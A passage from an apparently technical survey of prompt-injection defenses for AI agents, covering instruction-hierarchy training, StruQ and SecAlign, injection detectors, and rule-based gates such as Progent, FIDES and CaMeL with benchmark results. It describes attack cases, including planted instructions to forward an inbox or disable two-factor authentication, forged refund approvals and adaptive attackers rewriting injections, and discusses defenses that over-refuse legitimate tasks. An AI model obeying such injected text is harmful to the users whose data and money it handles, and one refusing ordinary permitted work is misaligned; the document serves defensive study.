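Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, work out in general when such a check is worthwhile. They study agents that act on stored facts that may be out of date, such as a delivery address saved sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use that address unchecked to send routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though the evidence for the address is the same in both cases. As the harm from a mistake increases, the best decision can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

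A check that is always right is better than refusing outright, however much a forgery would cost, as long as the check costs less than the cost of declining multiplied by the probability that the claim is true. In the refund example the check must cost less than $19.98, so the $5 call would still be worthwhile if a forgery cost $50 million. A check that can miss forgeries is worthwhile only up to a certain forgery cost. If the call missed one forgery in 100 and never rejected a genuine request, that point would be about $1.5 million, above which the company should refuse without calling.

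A check is also worthless if no answer could change the decision. If the company has already decided to refuse the claim because the traveller missed the deadline, calling the department head wastes $5, however much doubt it removes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a gate on these principles and tested it in simulation. With the action and the stored evidence held fixed, it ran checks in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium-stakes cases and 62.8% of the high-stakes cases. It let no harmful actions through in the high-stakes cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. However, someone has to set a number for the loss from each kind of mistake, and the researchers warn that a badly chosen number silently moves the line between acting and declining.

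### What constraints and learned judgment can change

External constraints can add verified evidence. If every approval goes into the department heads' record, software will find an entry for a genuine approval and none for a forged one, so the assistant can correctly pay the first claim and refuse the second. But the record covers only approvals. A claim with a real approval and invented receipts will still look like an honest one unless the company also checks the receipts.

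Other constraints fix the decision without adding evidence. The theorem is compatible with Dongol's proof that an agent is secure if it loses its risky tools before it reads anything untrusted. Such an agent never pays a forged request because it can't pay any request once it has read it. Its error rate is zero on attacks and 100% on legitimate requests.

Noninterference has a similar drawback, because the agent must ignore u altogether when it chooses consequential actions. The two error rates then add up to 1 for any genuine request and attack with the same verified evidence, even if the attacker's email is full of obvious mistakes.

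Constraints can also reduce the damage from an error without making the error less likely. Suppose a gate caps each payment at $500 and no genuine refund is larger. A forgery then costs $500 instead of $50,000. Paying all 1,000 emails now brings in $19,980 and loses $500, which is better than calling about each one, because the calls would cost $5,000 to prevent a $500 loss.

A learned judge handles whatever remains unverified. For an indistinguishable pair, it can only choose p, so training it to be more suspicious of these emails will also block more honest travellers. But most forgeries are not perfect copies, and a model can detect odd wording in an approval or an amount that doesn't fit the trip, which a rule written in advance would probably miss. The model can also choose which claims are worth a $5 call.

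The theorem still allows rules to stop some prompt injections. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the manager never delegates that action through other people's emails, no legitimate case looks the same, so a gate can block it without refusing anything the manager wants. The difficulty arises when the manager does want the agent to act on what outsiders report, as with the refund.

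### How much the theorem covers

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove what follows if an indistinguishable pair exists, but they don't show how often agents encounter one. They argue informally that such pairs will persist, because an attacker can invent any number of contexts while each method of verification covers only some of them. That seems right for an assistant that handles open-ended email, but much less so for an agent with a short list of permitted actions and a reliable record behind each. The "always" in the paper's title therefore goes further than the proof. They also assume in the proof that every action is either appropriate or not, although they acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about some norms.

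Verification removes the trade-off for any pair it separates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list several methods, including requiring cryptographic proof of who sent a message, checking outside records and asking the user. They add that the answer may also come after the event, which suggests holding a payment for a few days where the delay does little harm. But some claims have no record to check, and each method takes time or money, which is why their definition of verified evidence includes a budget. An agent that could check everything without spending time or money would face the trade-off only for facts that nobody had recorded.

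Imperfect clues also help on average. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics. In the version given in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), the lowest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of observations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is the special case in which the distance is zero.

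Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of forged emails but only 10% of genuine ones come from an address the company hasn't seen before. The distance is then 0.7. An assistant that refuses new addresses and pays the rest will pay 20% of forgeries and block 10% of genuine requests, so its error rates add up to 0.3. With the original stakes, it gains about $7,980 per 1,000 emails on average, which is less than the calls bring in but far better than refusing everyone.

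The attacker has some control over the distance, which weakens this reply. If forgers learn to write from familiar addresses, so that only 10% of their emails come from new ones, the clue carries no information and the same rule loses about $27,000 per 1,000 emails. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments, a model similarly kept rewriting its emails until the agent complied. A low average error on last year's forgeries is therefore weak evidence of future error against an attacker who is still revising them.

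People face the same limit. A clerk who has only the email and the same checks must also either pay some forgeries or turn away some honest travellers, so the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer the clerk to the agent. In practice the clerk often knows more, perhaps because they spoke to the department head yesterday or remember that the traveller was at the conference. Developers can give an agent some of that background through long-term memory and access to past messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to help agents check claims, but warn that it also gives attackers more to exploit. An attacker who can shape an agent's early exchanges may influence what it later accepts as normal.

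## Training models to rank their sources, and how they score on fixed tests

When no record or rule determines whether to act on an email, the model has to decide. Developers publish rules for how it should treat each kind of source, then train it on examples of the behavior they want.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system instructions come next, then the developer's, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Quoted text, attached files, images and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

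Users can implicitly give authority to text that an agent reads through a tool. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's instruction file. OpenAI therefore asks the model to ignore instructions in such text that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, the model should make its best guess and tell the user plainly what it assumed.

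To judge relevance, the model should consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user probably knows about and controls the source. An instruction file in the current project folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page should not be trusted.

A source can also become untrustworthy after the user has delegated authority to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it includes instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The agent should notice that no IT department would normally ask for this, and check with the user. This case is easy because the instructions are so alarming. If the attacker had changed only the address for reporting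 security incidents, the edit would have looked routine.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now treats manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Before, OpenAI treated it as one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

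The revision also has a new section on context, which covers what a model should conclude from memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The supplier may well be owed the money, so the agent is judging whether the new details are credible. Ordinary software could make the same comparison if somebody had stored the old details and written the rule. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully match it yet.

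Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude should take instructions from its principals (Anthropic, operators and users) and treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results only as information. Anthropic also asks Claude to judge how reliable these inputs are. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be skeptical of low-quality websites.

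The constitution also covers cases where another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give. Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check consequential approvals against other available information. The same applies to the traveller's refund email.

Both companies therefore set a firm default for authority and leave credibility largely to judgment. The best-known training methods mostly teach the default.

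### Teaching an order of authority

OpenAI researchers introduced this kind of training in the April 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They generated examples in which instructions at different levels either agreed or conflicted. For the examples that agreed, they split a request for, say, a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For those that conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

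The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that its defense against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Training can encourage over-refusal, because a model rewarded whenever an attack fails can earn the full reward by refusing everything. OpenAI designed *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from March 2026, to avoid this. Each task pairs a simple higher-level instruction, such as to answer only yes or no, with a lower-level message that pushes the model to break it. A short program grades the answer, and the tasks vary enough that no single strategy, such as refusing, earns a high reward on all of them. During training,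 another model keeps writing new lower-level messages.

Simple tasks make grading reliable but limit what the model can learn from it. A program can check whether an answer was yes or no, but not whether an agent was right to believe a traveller. To measure how well models follow the whole Model Spec, OpenAI has GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for that case, then give a score from 1 to 7 and a reason. Researchers test each rubric by comparing its results with human labels on sample answers. This grader can assess whether an agent was suitably cautious, but it can make mistakes.

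Some agents also need more levels of authority than current models handle well. A company's agent may take direction from a written policy, a department head, a manager and several other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Leading models of the time got only about 40% right when the number of conflicts grew. Ordinary software can sort twelve numbered instructions without error, but working out which of them conflict requires understanding what they mean.

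### StruQ and SecAlign

This training depends on the model knowing where each piece of text came from. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this in 2024 with StruQ, short for "structured queries". *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a secure front end combined with a specially trained model.

The front end is ordinary software that puts the user's instruction in one slot and the data in another, separated by reserved markers. It deletes any of these markers that appear in the data, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data slot and start a new instruction.

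Unlike a database running a parameterised query, the model has to learn not to follow instructions in the data slot. The researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into the data slot of some ordinary instruction-following examples. They kept the original answer as the correct one, so the model learned to carry on with the user's task.

StruQ shows the model only good answers. SecAlign, which Berkeley and Meta researchers published later in 2024, adds a bad answer to each example and trains the model to prefer the good one. A training example might look like this:

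| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction slot | Summarize this email in one sentence. |
| Data slot | A traveller's email about a delayed train, followed by a request to name three European capitals |
| Desired answer | The traveller's train was two hours late and they are asking for a refund. |
| Undesired answer | Paris, Rome and Madrid. |

The inserted instruction can be harmless, because the model is supposed to learn which slot to take instructions from. Researchers can produce such examples automatically by taking the inserted instruction from another example in the same dataset. They don't need people to rank the answers, since the slot already determines which one is right.

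SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. For each example, it minimizes the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here x is the whole input, including the inserted instruction, y⁺ is the desired answer and y⁻ is the undesired one. The model in training gives an answer y the probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy from before training gives it π₀(y|x). Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given change counts, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

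At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the desired answer twice as likely and the undesired one a tenth as likely. The bracket is then log 20, about 3.0, and the loss falls to 0.55. If the desired answer's probability stayed at its starting value, the undesired answer would have to become 10²⁰ times less likely for the loss to fall to 0.01. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so moderate changes to many tokens can produce a drop that large.

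StruQ's loss raises the probability of the desired answer but has no term for the undesired one, so it lowers that answer's probability only indirectly. SecAlign's loss falls as the gap between the two probabilities widens, which can happen even if both answers become less likely. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether the model still answers well.

In 2025, researchers from Meta and Berkeley released Meta SecAlign, two open-weight models based on Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added a separate message type for untrusted data, such as tool results. They also changed the training by varying where the inserted instruction appeared in the data, so the model couldn't simply learn to distrust the end of a document, and by using answers written by the original model, so that training would change its ordinary style less.

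In all these pairs, following the instruction in the data is the wrong choice. The model gets no practice with a user who wants it to obey a configuration file, although under OpenAI's rules it should recognize when a user wants this. The right choice also doesn't depend on whether a statement in the data is true, so the pairs teach the model about authority but not credibility.

### Scores against fixed attacks

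On the attacks its developers choose in advance, this training works well. The table gives the main published results, including the effect on ordinary use:

| Model and training | Fixed test | Security result | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruction hierarchy | Attempts to extract the system prompt | Defense improved by 63% | Some harmless requests refused |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, StruQ | More than a dozen attacks written without automated search | Attack success near 0% | Score on AlpacaEval 2 down 4.5% |
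| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SecAlign | The same attacks | Attack success near 0% | Score on AlpacaEval 2 preserved |
| GPT-5 mini, *IH-Challenge* | 16 tests of conflicting instructions | Average score up from 84.1% to 94.1% | Little loss of ability |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, so it measures general helpfulness rather than tool use. In the StruQ and SecAlign tests, the injected instruction told the model to print a certain word, and the attack counted as a success if the answer began with that word. Such attacks are simple to score, but an agent that resists them may not resist a plausible request to change a payment.

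Meta SecAlign offers better evidence on agents. It was trained on general instruction-following data with no agent tasks, and attack success on AgentDojo still fell to a few percent, so what the model learned generalized beyond its training examples.

The newest commercial models score higher still. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites figures OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the attack comes in the conversation, and 97.13% against indirect injection, where it comes in outside content. These scores correspond to 1 and 287 failures per 10,000 attempts, respectively. An agent that reads strangers' emails mostly faces indirect injection.

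Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that this kind of training leaves an underlying weakness, because as a model gets better at following instructions in context, it also becomes more vulnerable to injection. The recent scores suggest that developers can prevent this on fixed tests, but they don't show whether the same is true for attacks that no test includes.

### Detectors

Developers can also train a separate classifier to screen what the agent reads. The classifier scores how closely a piece of text resembles an injection, and the software then blocks the text or removes the suspicious part. This works with any model, including one that a company rents and can't retrain. But Wen and colleagues note that attackers can evade these classifiers and that false alarms remove material the agent needs.

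False alarms were a serious problem for early detectors, which tended to react to particular words. A classifier that has seen "ignore" in thousands of attacks may flag an email that asks a colleague to ignore yesterday's invoice. PIGuard introduces a detector trained to avoid this, along with a test called NotInject, made up of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. It reports that the accuracy of existing detectors dropped to around 60% on this test, not far above guessing.

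When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 in 10,000 emails contain an injection, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of harmless emails. It will catch 9 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. A manager who has to check every warning will probably stop checking carefully.

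Other detectors examine what happens after the agent has read the text. Copty and colleagues describe TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads untrusted data and looks for signs that its task has changed. This requires access to that internal activity, which companies using a hosted model don't have. MELON instead runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something other than the user is probably directing them.

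A detector's verdict can also depend on the agent's purpose. An agent that analyzes security threats may legitimately study a malicious email that a travel assistant should avoid. Copty and colleagues at Microsoft therefore give their detectors a profile of the agent, drawn from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose and permitted tasks, the tools and data it may use, and what it must never do.

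They tested this by having a detector sort 887 examples for 35 agents into legitimate requests, harmless requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0% to 100% that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The average over the four groups rose from 45% with the agent's raw documents to 79% with the profile. The most striking gain was on harmless requests outside the agent's job, from 8% to 76%. The detector had the relevant documents in both conditions, so much of the gain seems to come from putting them in a usable form.

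Copty and colleagues also ran detectors on more than 10,000 completed AgentDojo runs, using changes in the environment to determine which attacks had worked. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The detector with the profile scored 0.949, and one with no context scored 0.843. AlignmentCheck, an existing detector that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request, scored 0.909.

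These figures measure ranking, so they don't tell a company how many false alarms it will get at the threshold it chooses.

### What a fixed test leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that by July 2026 the company's latest models scored so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could hardly tell them apart. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks. Attackers who revise their text to get past a particular defense succeed much more often than scores on fixed tests suggest.

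An average over attempts also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each injected email had a 2.87% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who sent 24 would have a slightly better than even chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may reject one wording every time and accept another every time, in which case an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it until the model changes.

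The score also depends on task length and on where the attacker's text appears. Wen and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with an undefended agent. When the injection came in the first tool result, it succeeded in 16% of tasks with two tool calls, 40% of those with three and 61% of those with four. In the four-call tasks, the success rate fell to 15% when the injection came in the second result, 6% in the third and zero in the fourth.

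Wen and colleagues attribute this to memory. The injected text stays in the agent's context, and the model processes it again before every later decision. The tasks differ in other ways too, and an injection in the last result leaves the agent little to do, so memory may not explain the whole pattern. Still, a benchmark of short tasks could make an agent look safer than it would be on long ones.

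The choice of tasks also affects the usefulness score. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses on AgentPI, their benchmark of context-dependent tasks, and none combined high trustworthiness with high usefulness and low delay. Text-level defenses, which include filters, were efficient but failed against more sophisticated manipulation.

A fixed test of credibility would have to pair each forged approval with a genuine one and include the records or contacts an agent could use to tell them apart. The scorer would have to count the agent's calls as well as the refunds it paid, because an agent that phoned the department head about every email would make few mistakes, but the department head would soon stop answering.

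## Tests of rule-based gates and their cost in finished work

Rule-based gates have some of the lowest reported attack success rates, but they also block work that users want done. The amount they block depends on the tasks tested, and the most widely used benchmark understates it.

### Rules that a model drafts and software enforces

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list asks for a summary of the latest emails, sent as a message to the user's own Slack account, which is called alice. Once the agent has looked up that name, the policy contains this rule:

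```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

The rule permits any Slack message to alice and none to anyone else. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys and calls the email tool, the software blocks the call because no rule allows it. The software then returns an error message explaining why, and the agent can still post the summary. If a forbid rule and an allow rule both match a call, the forbid rule takes precedence.

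Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools. In the example, the first draft allows only a search for the to-do email. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. If it decides they may, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. An attacker can influence this step, because the result may contain injected instructions to grant more permissions.

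Ordinary software therefore compares the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing P would have blocked. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks the condition for all possible arguments. Any other change needs approval. In the example, adding the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack needs approval, but restricting the Slack messages to alice doesn't. Between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an injection controls the model that drafts the rules.

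*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews an earlier version of Progent and warns that an injection in a tool result could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The comparison detects such a change, but somebody still has to reject it.

### Scores on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and drafting the rules. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent kept its ability to finish tasks. To imitate a careless user, they approved every new permission automatically. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in this test, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o drafts rules.

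When the researchers kept the first draft of the policy for the whole task, attack success was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every new permission, but the researchers assumed this person would recognize and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, partly because harmless read-only tools were allowed from the start and few AgentDojo tasks call for new permissions midway. The gate also cut attack success on Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

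They left out two of the benchmark's travel attacks, which push the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned that anyone who controls a hotel's information could change it, and even a person couldn't detect the change. These attacks depend on the credibility of the information, which a rule about tools and arguments can do little to assess.

FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model, causes a far larger drop in finished tasks. In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test, also with GPT-4o, 152 injections worked against an ordinary agent and none worked against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified these after inspecting them. Without attacks, the ordinary agent finished an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, and FIDES finished 50%.

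Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES finishes 8% more tasks than a "basic planner", an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies. Those policies reduce the basic planner's completion rate to 42%. The comparison shows that hiding data works better under strict policies than letting them block the agent, but it doesn't measure how many fewer tasks an agent finishes because of the policies.

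FIDES finishes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent partly because the model has difficulty handling hidden variables, a problem that shrinks as models improve. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES finished 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. With the policies off, it finished only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary o1 agent. The rest of the shortfall is deliberate. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policies block payments after such a read. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks as ones where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

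Some of the finished tasks were lucky guesses. In one, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The policies allowed the change because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, mainly study adaptive attackers, but they also measured how much defenses reduced the ordinary work agents finished in three of AgentDojo's four environments. They dropped the office environment because in about half of its cases their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. On four of five models, CaMeL reduced finished work more than any other defense they tried, including two trained filters that cut it by a quarter to a half. Progent lowered the task completion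 rate by at most 7 percentage points.

A 2026 gate called ROPE also lost at most 7 points. It traces where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content rather than the user. Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so this test isn't independent.

A gate can block attacks without reducing the number of tasks an agent finishes. In AGENTSYS, a worker agent with its own context handles each tool call and returns only values in a fixed format to the main agent. Wen and colleagues report that this separation alone held attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and that further checks on the workers' tool calls and on suspicious text lowered it to 0.78%. The protected agent finished slightly more tasks than the unprotected one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the shorter context, since long tool results distract a model as well as giving attackers more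 opportunity.

These designs also need extra computation. FIDES makes a separate model call whenever it needs a fact from untrusted text, and Costa and colleagues note that this adds delay and uses more tokens. They hadn't optimized these calls, so the agent asked one question at a time. CaMeL also needs a second model to read untrusted text. Progent needs one model call to draft the rules and one or two after every tool call to keep them current, so a task with four tool calls needs five to nine extra model calls.

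### Why AgentDojo flatters gates

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan midway. In the other 91, it can work out the whole sequence of tool calls from the request. To pay a named bill, for example, it reads the file and then sends the money. A gate that holds the agent to its first plan blocks most attacks on such tasks, with almost no loss in completed tasks. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply a count of about 20, but they include every task in which the right calls depend on what the agent reads. By either count, a fixed plan suits most of the benchmark's tasks.

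AgentDojo also contains few useful instructions from outsiders. A real checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and an agent that ignores all such text will not complete the purchase. On AgentDojo, the same agent appears secure and fails few extra tasks.

The attackers' goals in benchmarks also make the attacks easier for a gate to block. Xiang and colleagues point out that these attacks usually aim at a tool call quite unlike the one the user wants, such as posting misinformation when the user asked for a summary. A rule can easily separate the two. An attack that changes a $100 transfer to $1,000 is much harder to catch, because the tool and the recipient are both correct.

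AgentDojo has a flaw that makes it harder than real life. It sometimes puts the injection in the main text of a harmless person's own website, where an outsider couldn't normally write. Li and colleagues put their injections in places such as an advertising banner.

### The retired billing address

A fixed plan can fail even without an attacker. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, an agent has to chart last week's sales, but the billing service it uses has changed its address. The agent's first request returns the code 410, which means the old address is permanently gone. To draw the chart, the agent has to find the new address in the documentation, send its request there and rewrite the code that reads the reply.

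CaMeL's fixed program can't make those repairs because none of them was in the plan. If Progent's first policy allows only the old address, the new address needs approval as an extra permission. The company gets no chart if it automatically refuses all new permissions, but if it grants them all, it will also accept an address that an attacker has planted in the documentation. A person who gets the request will see an unfamiliar address and has to know whether it belongs to the billing service.

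The engineer could have written a wider rule from the start, such as one that lets the agent read from any address on the billing service's domain. That rule would still work after a version change, but not after a move to another supplier. Engineers can prepare for the changes they expect, but an attacker can also use every extra permission.

Debugging shows the problem even more clearly, because each error determines the next step. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The first policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests, but the crash happens only on the live system, and the evidence is in a log that the policy doesn't cover. The agent can't know which files to change until it has read that log. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a tightly restricted model could judge some of these changes to plans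 and policies.

### Retests on changing tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to measure this. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which they combined with attackers' goals to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one useful instruction from an outside source. For example, a bank may hold a payment over $500 until the agent finds a one-time password in the user's inbox. The average task takes 7.1 steps and offers 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

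They retested CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT is a 2025 gate that plans from the user's request but has a model judge departures from the plan. The table shows their GPT-4o results alongside those from AgentDojo. Finished tasks are those the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Gate | Test | Attack success, without and with the gate | Tasks finished, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
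| Progent | AgentDojo, by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, by Costa and colleagues | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| AGENTSYS | AgentDojo, by Wen and colleagues | 0.78% with the gate | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CaMeL | Part of AgentDojo, by Ma and colleagues | Below 10% with the gate | Largest loss of any defense on four of five models |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | 37.8% → 0.8% | 53.3% → 30.0% |
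| Progent | AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |

On AgentDyn, the GPT-4o agent finished 32 of the 60 tasks without a gate, 18 with DRIFT, 4 with Progent and none with CaMeL. Agents using the eleven other models that Li and colleagues tried also finished none with CaMeL, so we can learn little from its perfect security score there. When there were more tools to choose from, the model that drafts Progent's rules often misjudged which tools a task needed. These mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

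Ranking the gates by this table would be unfair. Ordinary agents finished 84% of AgentDojo's tasks in Costa and colleagues' test but only 63.5% in Wen and colleagues', so the change within a row means more than a gate's percentage. The gates' developers also produced the first three rows, and they chose the models and the corrections to the scoring.

The AgentDyn rows also have problems. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that a cautious gate may rely on. They cite Progent under an older title and probably tested an earlier version. Li is also the lead author of DRIFT, which performed best of the three. CaMeL never claimed to handle plans that change, so it was bound to score very low on a benchmark made up entirely of such tasks. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because, they say, it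 needs extensive policies written for each environment.

Ma and colleagues retested the others on AgentDyn with two smaller models. With Progent, both models finished under 7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a gate. Of the defenses that stopped most of the fixed attacks, only ROPE avoided a large drop in finished tasks. That suggests much of such drops comes from trying to predict which tools a task will need, which ROPE doesn't do.

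A company would need to know how often its own tasks change midway. Suppose an agent with a gate finishes 80% of the tasks it can plan in advance and none of the others. If 6% of the company's tasks change midway, roughly as in AgentDojo, the agent will finish about 75% of its tasks. If half of the tasks change, it will finish 40%.

Rule-based gates look less worthwhile with newer models. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, it finished 16.7% of the tasks, and 0.2% of the attacks succeeded. Progent therefore cut finished work by more than three-quarters while preventing very few attacks. But Li and colleagues used a well-known attack template that recent models have probably seen in training, and they describe their attacks as weak against the latest models. The gate's benefit may therefore look small mainly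 because the attacks were weak.

Learned defenses can block useful work just as badly. The GPT-4o agent finished none of AgentDyn's tasks with the ProtectAI filter and 10% with PIGuard, because these trained filters failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta SecAlign trains resistance to attacks into the model itself, and its 70-billion-parameter version finished 55% of the tasks. However, 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

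### Two meanings of "brittle"

People call fixed rules brittle both when they block legitimate work, as with the retired billing address, and when they miss something nobody foresaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives an example of the second fault, in which a system permits outgoing mail and an injection can still send out sensitive data in a plausible email. The first fault shows up as unfinished tasks, even when nobody attacks, and the second as successful attacks.

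Progent's failures on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, were mostly of the second kind. Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust. They also treat attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires as outside Progent's scope. A forged approval is one example if the refund assistant is allowed to pay the traveller.

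A gate can block legitimate work and still let attacks through. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, an agent using Progent finished only 6.7% of tasks when nobody attacked. Under attack, it finished 3.8% of users' tasks, while 10.3% of attacks succeeded.

Adding conditions to a rule stops more attacks but also blocks more work, and loosening the rule does the reverse. A single adjustment may not be enough to fix a rule. For example, CaMeL's payment rule, which Xiang and colleagues criticize, is too strict about the recipient and too loose about the amount.

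Better information can reduce both faults. If the company keeps a directory of its services' current addresses, and only its engineers can edit that directory, a gate can look up the new billing address there and allow it without asking anyone. It can also reject an address that an attacker has planted in the documentation. But the directory helps only with the services it lists, and only while the entries are up to date.

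## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defense

An adaptive attacker uses the defense's response to each attempt to write the next one, so a test that allows only one attempt can badly understate the risk. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested agents against an attacker model in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read the agents' earlier replies and change its approach each round, while the agents remembered nothing. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, so a single-round test would have made these agents look almost immune.

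Cryptographers have planned for informed attackers since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Few developers of language model defenses have followed that advice.

### Twelve published defenses

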